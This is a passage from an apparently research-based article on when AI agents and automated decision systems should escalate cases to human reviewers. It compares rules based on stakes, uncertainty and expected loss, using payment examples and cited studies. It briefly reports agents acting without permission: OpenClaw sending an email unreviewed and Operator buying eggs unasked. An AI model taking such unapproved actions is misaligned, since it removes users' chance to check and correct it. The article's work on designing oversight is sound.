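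The researchers chose five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. Each student completed all five using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven points, including how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes, as the researchers set them | Wanted the agent to ask first | Trust |
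|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 2.85 | 3.90 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | Moderate | 4.65 | 3.10 |
| Comparing three internship offers | Moderate | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | Low | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | High | 2.40 | 3.80 |

The email stood out from every other task by a statistically significant margin. All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw had sent it without showing it to them first. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning discomfort that the agent acted without permission, even when the result was good.

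They conclude that irreversibility combined with visibility to other people, rather than stakes alone, seems to drive the demand for confirmation. The assignment check had the highest stakes in their design and the lowest demand for confirmation. However, in that task the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing material, and the student could check the answer before submitting anything. If reversibility counts as a dimension of stakes, the result supports escalating by stakes. It suggests that users judge an action by the harm it can do before they can step in, not by how important its subject is.

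The study can't show whether irreversibility or visibility to someone else mattered more, because the email had both. All the students did the tasks in the same order. They rated the email task the least successful, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some may have wanted to approve the email before it was sent because it was not very good. The sample was small and technically skilled, and an agent that shows drafts before sending them might have produced a different result. The ratings show what students wanted to approve, but not whether their approval would have prevented any harm.

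### How developers decide when an agent must ask

OpenAI used similar distinctions for Operator, an agent it released in 2025 that could use websites on a person's behalf. According to the *Operator System Card*, OpenAI classified actions by how severe the risk was and how easily someone could reverse a bad result. Operator had to ask for explicit confirmation before steps such as making a financial transaction, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and OpenAI barred it from trading stocks. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reported that ChatGPT's later agent mode also asks before it makes a purchase or sends an email, and refuses bank transfers.

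OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a simpler rule for a newer product, agents that companies build for their own staff. By default, a person must approve any write, meaning any action that can change something in a connected application. The agent's builder can alter this setting. Administrators can also limit the values that an action accepts, for instance by allowing emails only to company addresses. Software can easily identify writes, but the category is broad enough to include both adding a note to a calendar and emailing every customer.

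OpenAI relies on users to be cautious with some tasks. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* recommends taking over from the agent to enter passwords and avoiding requests like "Check my email and handle everything." OpenAI introduced background agents called Dots in September 2026, and the guidance was to always review consequential work, according to *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an article by the consultancy AI Guild Blue. Changing a password remains the user's job, but users have to work out for themselves which of the agent's other work is consequential.

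A confirmation rule can also fail. AARP reports that in February 2025 Operator "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist. If a model has to recognise a purchase before it asks for permission, the safeguard still depends on the model, a weakness that a check in the payment software would avoid.

Pochampally and colleagues would let users set permissions by type of action, so that an agent always asks before sending an email but never before searching files. They warn that users who face too many settings may allow everything or block everything. Either choice would remove the distinction between types of action.

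### When most of the costly cases are already right

The main objection to escalating by stakes is that it sends people many correct decisions to review. The large payments in the earlier example have a 0.2% chance of error, so reviewers would confirm 499 correct ones for every wrong one. The rule is also little help to an operator whose cases are nearly all high-stakes. Suppose a lender decides 2,000 mortgage applications a day and has staff to review 200. The loans differ somewhat in size, but a wrong refusal could cause almost any applicant to lose a home.

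Supporters can answer the first part with arithmetic. At €2 each, 500 reviews cost €1,000 and on average reach one error that would cost €40,000. Even if reviewers caught only one such error in ten, they would prevent an average of €4,000 of losses for that €1,000. At that catch rate, reviews would pay for themselves until the error rate fell below one in 2,000, so a system that is right 99.9% of the time would still be worth checking. With perfect reviewers, the break-even error rate would be one in 20,000.

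The objection also assumes that the operator knows how often the costly decisions are right. That rate is hard to measure because costly cases are often rare. After checking 300 large payments and finding no errors, a company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. At 1%, each €2 review would prevent an average loss of €400 if the reviewer caught every error.

Operators can also reduce the number of reviews. AI Guild Blue proposes asking for live approval only when an action is both high-stakes and irreversible. An agent would carry out high-stakes but reversible actions and list them in a digest for the user to read later. A fixed rule would handle minor irreversible actions, and minor reversible ones would go ahead. This avoids many interruptions, but the digest is safe only if the action is still reversible when the user reads it. An online shop can correct a wrong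 price the next morning, but by then it may have sold its whole stock.

None of this helps the mortgage lender much, because its reviewers have time for one application in ten and the stakes are high in nearly all of them. To choose well, they need to know which decisions are most likely to be wrong. The argument for checking large payments relied on the same information, since it compared the cost of a review with both the error rate and the size of the loss.

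## The case for combining the two as expected loss

Ranking cases by expected loss uses both stakes and model uncertainty, because the harm a review prevents depends on both. The mortgage lender who can check one application in ten needs to know which decisions are likely to be wrong, and the accountant with 500 unclear receipts needs to know which ones matter.

### The rule for a single case

Chow's rule compares the cost of a review with *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the automated decision is wrong and *L* is the loss if it is. It uses the same *L* for every case and assumes that reviewers correct every error. Suppose instead that *L* depends on the case and that a review, at a cost of *c*, corrects only a share *r* of the errors. A reviewed case then costs *c* + (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L* on average, and review is the cheaper choice when

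*c* + (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L* < *p* × *L*.

Subtracting (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L* from both sides gives the rule:

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the loss that a review averts on average.

Dividing both sides of the rule by *r* × *L* gives *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*), so the chance of error that justifies a review falls as the possible loss grows. Suppose a review costs $8 and corrects 90% of errors. A company should then review a $40 payment if its chance of error is above 22%, a $900 payment if it is above 1%, and a $250,000 payment if it is above about 1 in 28,000.

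Now imagine four payments waiting in that company's system.

| Payment | Loss if wrong | Chance of error | Loss averted by a review, on average | Saving after the $8 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | 0.45 | $16.20 | $8.20 |
| B | $250,000 | 0.002 | $450.00 | $442.00 |
| C | $250,000 | 0.00001 | $2.25 | −$5.75 |
| D | $900 | 0.10 | $81.00 | $73.00 |

Payment C is as large as B, but its chance of error is so small that a review isn't worth $8. The decision on payment A is almost as likely to be wrong as right, but a review is expected to save only slightly more than it costs.

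### When reviewers have time for only some cases

A company with time for two reviews checks A and D if it escalates by model uncertainty, and averts $97.20 in losses. If it escalates by stakes, it checks B and C and averts $452.25. If it escalates by expected loss, it checks B and D and averts $531. The two reviews cost $16 in total under each rule. Escalating by uncertainty corrects more than five times as many errors on average as escalating by expected loss (about 0.50 compared with 0.09), but it averts less than a fifth as much loss.

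If the company can review *k* cases, it should choose those with the *k* largest savings, leaving out any with negative savings. Yu and colleagues prove this using the fact that reviewing one case doesn't change what reviewing another would save, so the total savings are the sum of the individual savings.

Each additional review saves less because the cases that benefit most from review come first. The first review saves $442, the second saves $73 and the third saves $8.20, while a fourth would lose $5.75. A manager can use these figures to work out what extra reviewers would be worth.

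The company may not know in advance how many cases its reviewers will reach. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, prove that working down the list in order of expected reward is still best. Suppose the reviewers will certainly handle one case and have a 60% chance of reaching another. Putting B before D averts $450 + 0.6 × $81 = $498.60 on average, while putting D first averts only $351. Vanderschueren and colleagues also criticise standard classifier training for giving as much weight to accurate probabilities for cases that nobody will reach as for those near the top. They train the ranking directly instead.

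A long queue also makes each review more expensive. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts both the reviewer's time and the delay to other work as costs of a review, so the level of doubt that justifies a review rises as the queue grows. If the delay adds $10 to every review in the example, each review costs $18. Payment A then no longer qualifies for review, but B and D still do.

### Reviewers who introduce errors

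A reviewer can also overturn a correct decision. Let *s* be the share of correct decisions that reviewers spoil and *M* the harm of spoiling one. The rule becomes

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *s* × *M*.

Suppose reviewers wrongly stop 2% of genuine payments, and stopping a genuine $250,000 payment costs $5,000 in penalties. Reviewing C then prevents $2.25 in expected losses but adds about $100 in expected penalties, on top of the $8 review cost. Reviewing B adds the same $100 but prevents $450, so it is still worthwhile. The added penalties most weaken the case for reviewing confident decisions, because nearly all of those decisions are correct and reviewers can wrongly overturn more of them.

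*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a version for software that reads invoices and bank statements. This version includes *h*, the chance that a value is still wrong after review, whoever caused the error. Review is worthwhile only when *p* > *h* + *c* / *L*. For a $40 payment and an $8 review, *c* / *L* is 20 percentage points, so the threshold depends mostly on the price of the review. For a $250,000 payment, it is about 0.003 points, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the reviewer's reliability. Reviewing B is worthwhile if one reviewed payment in 1,000 is still wrong, but it increases the expected loss if one in 200 is.

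Reviewers lower accuracy on any group of cases where they are right less often than the model. For river-temperature forecasts, Yu and colleagues calculated a break-even reviewer accuracy of 93.05%, and their measurements put the break-even point between 90% and 95%. But a review that lowers accuracy can still reduce harm. Suppose a model approves 1,000 payments of $10,000 each and is wrong about 10 of them. Reviewers catch nine of the errors but also stop 30 genuine payments, which costs $50 each. Accuracy falls from 99% to 96.9%, but losses fall from $100,000 to $11,500, or to $19,500 including the cost of the reviews.

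The share of errors that reviewers correct also varies from case to case. If they catch only one in ten errors in payments like B, reviewing B would avert $50, and they should review D first. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, therefore rank cases by the gap between the algorithm's expected error and the human's. They also point out that the effort saved on easy cases can go toward second opinions on hard ones, so even an algorithm that beats doctors on average should not decide every case.

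*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) combines these elements for fraud alerts. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another predicts how likely each analyst is to judge the alert correctly. A solver then assigns the alerts to minimise the total cost of errors within each analyst's workload limit. The method needs only one analyst's decision on each past alert, and the list of available analysts can change each day. In tests with simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

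### How the loss came to depend on the case

People compared the chance of an error with the ratio of review cost to loss before machine learning adopted the method. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model and cites work by Murphy from 1977. In that model the loss is a single number. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) explained how to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost when costs differ between cases, and described research on the subject as "only just beginning".

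Elkan's example is a bank that approves or refuses card transactions. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraud, and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a genuine transaction. It can therefore be rational to refuse a large transaction that is probably genuine. The bank should refuse a $100 transaction if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 transaction if it is above 3.8%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, because the earnings the bank gives up by refusing a genuine transaction also rise with the amount.

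The cost of having a person check a transaction need not grow with the amount. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) gave every fraud alert the same administrative cost and every missed fraud a cost equal to the transaction. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) derived the probability of fraud above which a transfer should be checked, which is the cost of the check divided by the amount. In their example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and a check costs €10. Letting the transfer through loses €100 on average, so the bank should check it even though it is probably genuine. With a €10 check, the threshold is 10% for a €100 transfer, 1% for €1,000 and 0.1% for €10,000.

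These thresholds require calibrated probabilities, as Höppner and colleagues stress. A score that only ranks the transfers correctly by suspicion is not enough. Suppose a badly calibrated model reported the square of each true probability for the four payments. The order of doubt would still be A, D, B, C, so a company that escalates by doubt would notice no difference. But B's expected loss would appear to be $1 instead of $500, and a company that escalates by expected loss would check D and A.

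The loss may need estimating too. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* points out that the loss and its probability are generally not independent, and that the cases with known losses are not representative of all cases. For example, if a company learns the loss from a mistake only when the mistake gets past its reviewers, and the reviewers stop the worst mistakes, its records will understate the average loss.

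### When the model is wrong about one payment

Suppose the model wrongly reports a 0.00001 chance of error for B, whose true chance is still 0.002. A fraudster could cause this by altering the supplier's stored bank details. B's calculated expected loss drops from $500 to $2.50, the same as C's. The company that goes by expected loss now checks A and D and averts $97.20, which is no better than going by doubt alone. The company that goes by stakes still checks B and C and averts $452.25, because it doesn't use the probability.

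Which policy is better in the long run depends on how often the model is wrong about B. Escalating by expected loss averts $78.75 more than escalating by stakes alone when the model is right about B, and $355.05 less when it is wrong. If the same four payments came up every day, escalating by stakes alone would avert more in total once the model was wrong about B on more than about 18% of days.

This is the main weakness of the expected-loss rule. A very small probability can make the expected loss small whatever the stakes, and very small probabilities are the hardest to verify. Operators who accept the argument for expected loss therefore often add protection against a wrong probability. The next table applies several such hybrid rules to the four payments, again with two reviews. Where a rule leaves a tie or selects too many payments, the figure is the average for a random choice among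 them.

| Rule | Loss averted, model right about B | Loss averted, model wrong about B |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt alone | $97.20 | $97.20 |
| Stakes alone, or mandatory review above $10,000 | $452.25 | $452.25 |
| Expected loss | $531.00 | $97.20 |
| Either signal: confidence below 80%, or amount above $10,000 | $312.30 | $312.30 |
| Required confidence of 50% up to $100, 95% up to $10,000 and 99.9% above that | $531.00 | $81.00 |
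| Expected loss, assuming at least a 0.0002 chance of error above $10,000 | $531.00 | $307.13 |
| Expected loss, assuming at least a 0.0005 chance of error above $10,000 | $452.25 | $452.25 |
| One review by expected loss, one at random | $483.15 | $237.15 |

The figures depend on these particular payments and limits, but they show what each kind of protection gives up.

### Escalating on either signal

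The simplest hybrid escalates a case if either signal is high enough. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives it as a formula for AI agents:

Escalate ⇔ *p*(success) < *τ*(conf), or action ∈ *A*(irreversible), or cost > *B*(auto).

Here *p*(success) is the agent's estimated chance of success and *τ*(conf) is the lowest acceptable confidence. *A*(irreversible) is the set of irreversible actions, and *B*(auto) is the amount the agent may spend by itself. Any one condition is enough to trigger a review. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) instead lists conditions that must all hold before a decision is automated, including high confidence, low risk and sufficient authority for the decision.

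This rule protects against confident errors in high-stakes cases, since Payment B goes to a person whatever the model's confidence. The rule also needs no multiplication, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a deleted folder or an embarrassing email.

The rule can miss payments with moderate uncertainty and moderate stakes. Payment D has a 10% chance of error and $900 at risk, both below the limits in the table, so the rule lets it through. It escalates A, although D's expected loss is five times as high. It also sends three payments to reviewers who have time for two, and doesn't rank them. If the company counts every payment as irreversible, as Roitman's advice on approving purchases suggests, the rule sends all four to a person and no longer selects among them.

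### Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

The confidence threshold can instead rise with the stakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write Chow's threshold as a minimum confidence of 1 − *c* / *L*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from an error. If a review costs $8, an agent should be at least 80% confident before risking $40, and at least 99.1% confident before risking $900.

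In practice, operators usually sort actions into a few tiers. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) assigns 15 permissions to three risk levels and recommends minimum confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for granting them. If those scores were calibrated, the thresholds would allow up to a 20% chance of error at the strictest level and 60% at the loosest. Under the expected-loss rule, that threefold difference suits harms that also differ threefold. If the harms differ a thousandfold, the allowed chances of error should too.

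Tiers keep low-stakes, uncertain cases out of the review queue and are easier to explain than a formula, but they give almost no protection against confident errors. If the model assigns B a 0.00001 chance of error, B passes even the 99.9% requirement in the table, and the company averts only $81, by reviewing D.

### Assuming a minimum chance of error

A company can refuse to believe very small probabilities when a lot is at stake. The reasoning comes from work on catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents in particle physics. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. The full chance of a disaster is

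P(disaster) = P(disaster, if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if flawed) × P(flawed).

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The correction matters only for very small probabilities. An estimate of 10% might move only to 10.001%.

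The same calculation applies to payment B. Suppose 1% of the model's near-certain scores on large payments rest on something false, such as a forged bank record, and 2% of the payments with those faulty scores are wrong. The chance of error is then about 0.0002, or 20 times the model's estimate. Using this as a minimum for every large payment doesn't change which payments the company checks in the example while the model is right, because B and D still rank highest. When the model is wrong about B, the company checks D and has an even chance of checking B as well. It can't do better than that, because B and C now look identical.

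A minimum of 0.0005 puts both large payments first whatever the model's output, so the rule works like escalating by stakes alone. A higher minimum protects more against false confidence but makes less use of the model's ability to tell cases apart.

Past checks can help set the cautious minimum. After *n* checks without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 / *n*, so the minimum is 0.0005 after 6,000 clean checks and 0.0002 after 15,000. Lonkar warns that this assumes independent cases. Invoices from a single supplier's template are likely to be right or wrong together, so 6,000 of them provide much less evidence than 6,000 independent cases would.

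Ord and colleagues consider the objection that any argument might be flawed, so no amount of evidence would ever be enough. They answer that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt even if it can't remove it. For a payment, the equivalent of a second argument is a phone call to the supplier on a number the company already had. Running the same model again on the same forged record reduces the doubt very little.

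Yu and colleagues set a minimum error probability for unfamiliar cases instead of costly ones. If an input lies outside the range of the training data, their system assumes at least a 50% chance of error, regardless of the model's own estimate. If the reviewer is reliable and an error costs more than twice as much as a review, every unfamiliar case then goes to a person. This protects against errors when a model is moved to new conditions, but when they transferred their model to ten other river stations, the system flagged every case. The minimum also wouldn't help with an invoice that a fraudster has designed to look ordinary.

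### Mandatory review

Some operators exclude certain decisions from the calculation. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) lets an agent managing charging stations act alone when its confidence is at least 0.90, but never on emergency stops, grid protection relays or high-voltage contactors. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes grades of control for banks. An agent could carry out small reversible acts by itself and intermediate ones with supervision afterwards. A person would have to approve acts above a threshold, and the agent could not carry out some acts at all. The paper leaves the thresholds for future work.

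A failed check can also trigger mandatory review. In Lonkar's invented example, a model reads an outgoing payroll payment of 480,000 rupees on a bank statement as money coming in. The running balance no longer adds up, so the system sends the entry to a person and blocks it from the accounts. The check doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it is useful when that confidence is misplaced.

Mandatory review protects against any error in the probability, including errors nobody has anticipated, but it uses up reviewer capacity. In the example, both reviews go to large payments, one of which hardly needed checking, and D goes through without review. Operators who use such a limit need enough reviewers for everything above it, plus some for the cases below.

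### Random checks

Under any of these rules, if nobody reviews confident decisions, their error rate stays unknown, and a false score like B's can persist for years.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a few random checks to adjust its confidence threshold. The system audits every decision below the threshold and a small random share of those above it, such as 5%. An error found by a 5% spot check counts as 20 errors, since on average 19 others like it would have gone unaudited. If the operator is willing to let 10% of errors go unaudited, each error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 17 steps, and each error found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. Over time, the share of errors that go unaudited settles near 10%, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated or change.

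The method assumes that the auditor always finds the right answer, and it counts all errors equally. Its guarantee is also weak when errors are rare. With a 5% spot check and a step size of 0.05, it guarantees a gap from the target of at most 40 divided by the expected number of errors. That is one percentage point after 4,000 expected errors, but 100 points after 40, which is no guarantee at all. Large payments may produce only a few errors a year, so an operator could spot-check them more often than small ones. This would also improve the chance of catching a costly error when it occurs.

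Random checks also burden the people checked. The US tax authority, the IRS, audits some taxpayers because they look likely to owe money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) combines these targeted audits with random ones, which are needed for a sound estimate of how much tax goes unpaid overall. Its method is designed to keep the number of random audits small, because they burden people who have paid what they owe.

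### Ruinous and irreversible losses

Even with correct probabilities, expected loss can be a poor guide if a single loss would be ruinous. For example, suppose an escrow firm, which holds buyers' money until a sale is complete, has $1 million of its own and makes 1,000 transfers of $1 million a year. Each transfer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going to the wrong account and never being recovered, so its expected loss is $100. If a review catches every error and costs $110, a firm following the expected-loss rule would review none. But it would then have a 9.5% chance of being ruined in any year, and a 63% chance over ten years. Reviewing every transfer would cost only $10,000 a year more than the average loss. Many owners would pay that, just as people buy insurance that costs more than the average claim.

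A defender of expected loss can reply that the example sets *L* too low, because ruin also means that staff lose their jobs and clients lose their money. If the full harm is $1.5 million, each transfer has an expected loss of $150 and the rule is to review them all. This reply is sound, but it makes the decision depend heavily on a dollar estimate of ruin that is hard to defend.

An average also doesn't show whether losses happen together. A thousand payments of $10,000, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failing, have a combined expected loss of $10,000. A thousand payments that all depend on one bank record with a 0.1% chance of being false have the same expected loss, so a rule that scores one case at a time treats the two groups alike. In the first group, the company will probably lose at most two payments. In the second, it will usually lose nothing, but it may lose $10 million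 at once.

An operator can deal with this by limiting the chance of the worst errors instead of assigning them a loss. Lonkar's method selects the confidence threshold with the lowest average loss, but only from thresholds that keep each critical type of error below a set rate and the reviewers' workload within their capacity. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system is not allowed to act without review. Each limit must hold separately because a good average can hide a disastrous weakness. For example, if five qualities count equally, software that is perfect on four but always gets the amount wrong scores 80%, which beats software that scores 70% on all five.

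Showing that a system meets such limits can take thousands of error-free checks, so making the action reversible is often easier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that builds and defends software, calls reversibility the most important criterion for automation because it "converts an error into a cost". If the escrow firm's bank held each transfer for a day and could still cancel it, a mistake caught in time would mean a delay and some staff time, and the average would again be a reasonable guide.

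Zhang and colleagues build this distinction into their control layer for AI agents. In their design, reversibility determines which safeguards the layer may use, rather than multiplying the harm by some factor. The layer can try out a reversible change in a sandbox, but it can never do this with an irreversible commitment, which it can instead ask a person to approve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that people can't approve each action when decisions have to be made faster than anyone could review them. The operator must then choose between automating without that approval and not automating.

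Giving extreme losses special treatment can overload reviewers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that a sufficiently large possible disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. It discusses the objection that this would prohibit almost anything if someone claims a big enough disaster, and replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That reply doesn't help with a payment that has a one in 100,000 chance of error. Escalation is less restrictive than prohibition, since a person only has to look at the case. But if anyone can move a case to the front of the queue by calling its consequences catastrophic, reviewers will soon have no time for the rest. The operator therefore needs to base the stakes on something it can verify, such as the amount of a transfer or a fixed list of irreversible actions.

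## Which rule prevents the most harm for the same effort

Ranking decisions by expected loss should prevent the most harm for a given amount of review, if its inputs are right. A fair test has to give every rule the same effort, and which rule does best can depend on whether effort is measured in computing or in people's time. Few studies compare the rules directly, and nearly all of those simulate the decisions, the reviewers or both.

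### Simulated AI agents

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison by simulating agents making tool calls (requests to other programs, such as searching a database or sending money). Each of their 20 runs had 6,000 tasks of 20 actions, for a total of 120,000 actions. Of these, 58% only read information, 28% made reversible changes and 14% were irreversible. Every action had a chance of failing and a harm score between 0 and 1, mostly below 0.20 for reading and above 0.55 for irreversible actions.

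An action could go ahead unchecked or receive one of three checks. Verification let 42% of errors through and used 1 unit of computing. A sandbox trial let 15% through, used 1.6 units and worked only for reversible changes. Human approval let 4% through, used 2.2 units and was available only for irreversible actions with high estimated harm.

Three of the rules ranked the actions and gave the top-ranked ones the strongest check available. The fourth, CASEL's rule, chose the check with the lowest total of expected remaining harm and penalties for computing and for interrupting a person. All four used an average of 0.486 units of computing per action. In the table, a serious error is one with a harm score of at least 0.45.

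| Rule | Tasks with a serious error | Mean harm per task | Tasks with no error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0.428 | 29.5% | 0% |
| Doubt | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Stakes | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Doubt × stakes | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL's cost rule | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.0% | 8.7% |

Ranking by stakes allowed the fewest serious errors because it sent nearly every irreversible action to a person. Given how much of the budget each check uses, it appears to have used the rest on sandbox trials and never checked a read-only action. Many smaller errors therefore went through, which raised the mean harm and left the fewest tasks free of error. Ranking by doubt verified about 14% of all actions, nearly all of them read-only. It left the most tasks free of error, a measure that counts every error equally, but did worst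 on both measures of harm.

Escalating by the product of stakes and model uncertainty gave the lowest mean harm, the measure closest to what the expected-loss rule is meant to minimise. Mean harm was 0.064 lower than when escalating by uncertainty alone, but only 0.016 lower than when escalating by stakes alone.

The rules used the same amount of computing but different amounts of human effort. Ranking by stakes required about 16,600 approvals per run, twice as many as ranking by doubt. An operator short of reviewers might prefer the cost rule, which came close to the product's mean harm with about 30% fewer approvals. When Zhang and colleagues also added a cost for interruptions and matched the two rules on total cost, the cost rule had slightly lower mean harm (0.123 compared with 0.126) but still had more tasks with a serious error.

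A simpler test allowed only verification, which takes no human time, and every rule verified 48.6% of the actions. Mean harm was 0.233 for the doubt rule, 0.195 for the stakes rule, and 0.194 for the cost rule, which amounts to ranking by the product when only one check is available. For the same effort, using stakes instead of doubt reduced harm considerably, but using both made almost no further difference.

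### What reversibility added

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the cost rule's gain to matching the check to how reversible the action is. When they allowed the rule to use only verification, the share of tasks with a serious error rose from 7.02% to 15.53%. But this also removed the two strongest checks, so it doesn't isolate the value of knowing which actions are reversible. Verifying every action took about twice as much computation, and 15.47% of tasks still had a serious error.

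The type of check also mattered when the instructions were unclear. In a version of the simulation where 10% of actions lacked information about what the user wanted, the cost rule included the option of asking the user a question. Questions were assumed to remove 95% of the resulting errors. Serious errors occurred in 8.4% of tasks under this rule, compared with 18.5% under the same rule without questions and 16.4% under the product rule.

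Zhang and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, how well every check in these experiments works, including that people stop 96% of the errors they see. Ranking by stakes benefits most from that figure because it sends the most actions to people. When every check was half as effective, the cost rule's rate of serious errors tripled to 21.0%, but ranking by doubt was still worse at 24.3%.

The cost rule also prevented more harm than escalating by model uncertainty when every estimated chance of failure was halved. This is a mild test because it keeps the actions in the same order, whereas a single forged invoice would change that order.

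### Limits on cumulative risk

Zhang and colleagues also gave each task a risk budget. Once the estimated harm from a task's unchecked actions would exceed 0.08, further actions needed a check. With the same amount of computing, the share of tasks with a serious error rose to 11.82% and mean harm rose to 0.167. The budget often ran out late in a task, so the agent used computing to check low-risk actions. The budgeted version also sent only 4.3% of actions to a person. With the same number of approvals, it did about as well as the version without a budget.

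A cumulative limit can be more useful than a limit on each action when many agents add to the same exposure. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, for a company that would accept $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure. A price alert then gave them all a reason to buy at once. With limits on each order, exposure averaged 2.4 times what the company would accept, and 48 times with 1,000 agents. A shared budget kept the average at 0.48 times and kept exposure within the limit in all 300 runs, but it allowed only 14% of the purchases that the alert prompted.

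In the first simulation, earlier actions in a task did not make later ones more dangerous, but in the second, each extra purchase brought the company closer to a loss it could not accept. A rule that scores one case at a time misses this buildup. The shared budget also depends on charging the correct amount for each purchase. When Mohammadi charged half that amount, exposure exceeded the limit in 32% of runs.

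### A better ranking of errors that cost more

Yu and colleagues tested whether combining a model's confidence with other signals, such as disagreement between models and how unusual the day was, would reduce the total penalty from decisions about water temperature in the Columbia River. They kept the penalties from their salmon example (100 for a missed dangerous day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review) and assumed that the reviewer was always right. Given one wrong and one correct prediction, the combined estimate ranked the wrong one as more doubtful 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for confidence alone. Yet over 1,208 test days its average penalty was 0.567 units a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's confidence rule.

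The richer estimator sent 44.0% of days to review, compared with 31.0% for Chow's rule. It was trained on 1,195 days with only about 98 errors, too few to place "safe" predictions reliably above or below their 1% threshold. The published figures imply that the model called about 42% of the test days safe, so the estimator probably sent nearly all of those to review. An estimator can rank cases better overall and still rank them poorly near the threshold where the decision changes.

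It isn't clear whether Chow's rule accounted for the unequal penalties when choosing cases in this test. Yu and colleagues scored every rule with the same penalties, but they don't give the threshold they used for Chow's, and its total penalty is consistent with either one threshold for all predictions or a separate one for each verdict. The result therefore isn't evidence that ignoring stakes lowers the total penalty.

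A second comparison avoids this problem. For 12 other models, Yu and colleagues recalibrated the confidence score on the same data as the richer estimator and applied the same unequal costs to both. The richer estimator had a lower cost for seven of the models, but its average cost was 0.008 units a day higher, a difference that could be due to chance. It was much more useful for a model they had deliberately made overconfident, where it cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566.

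Another way to use the stakes, which needs no reviewers, is to predict "dangerous" on weaker evidence. This reduced the loss to 0.596 units a day, from about 2.6 for the unadjusted model. Reviewing 44% of days with the richer estimator reduced it by only another 0.03 units. The approach works because false alarms do little harm here, so it would be less attractive to a bank that loses customers when it blocks genuine payments.

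*DOiT* (2026) points out that in money-laundering investigations, a better ranking of suspicious transactions does not necessarily produce a better ranking of accounts. If investigators review accounts, a test should compare the rules on the same number of accounts.

### Posts with very different audiences

Social media is a good test of combining stakes and uncertainty because one harmful post may reach a few people while another reaches millions. In *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) simulated a review queue using the real daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos, whose total views ranged from 18 to 509 million. They gave each video a random chance of breaking the rules and let reviewers check between 1% and 20% of the queue.

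LinkedIn has ranked posts by the chance of a violation alone, which in this setting is the same as ranking by doubt about leaving a post up. Meta has multiplied that chance by a post's recent views, and a third method multiplies it by predicted future views. Both methods that include views did better than ranking by the chance of a violation alone.

Gocmen and colleagues scored each video by adding its recent views to a capped prediction of its future views, then multiplying the sum by the chance of a violation. The cap, about 9.9 million views, limits how far an unreliable prediction of huge popularity can move a video up the queue. The score reduced views of violating videos by at least 3.6%, and it needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews to match either of the other two methods that used views.

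The comparison behind these gains assumes that a video's chance of breaking the rules is unrelated to its audience size. It also treats every view of a violating video as equally harmful, although Meta's ranking takes severity into account.

### Fraud teams with limited time

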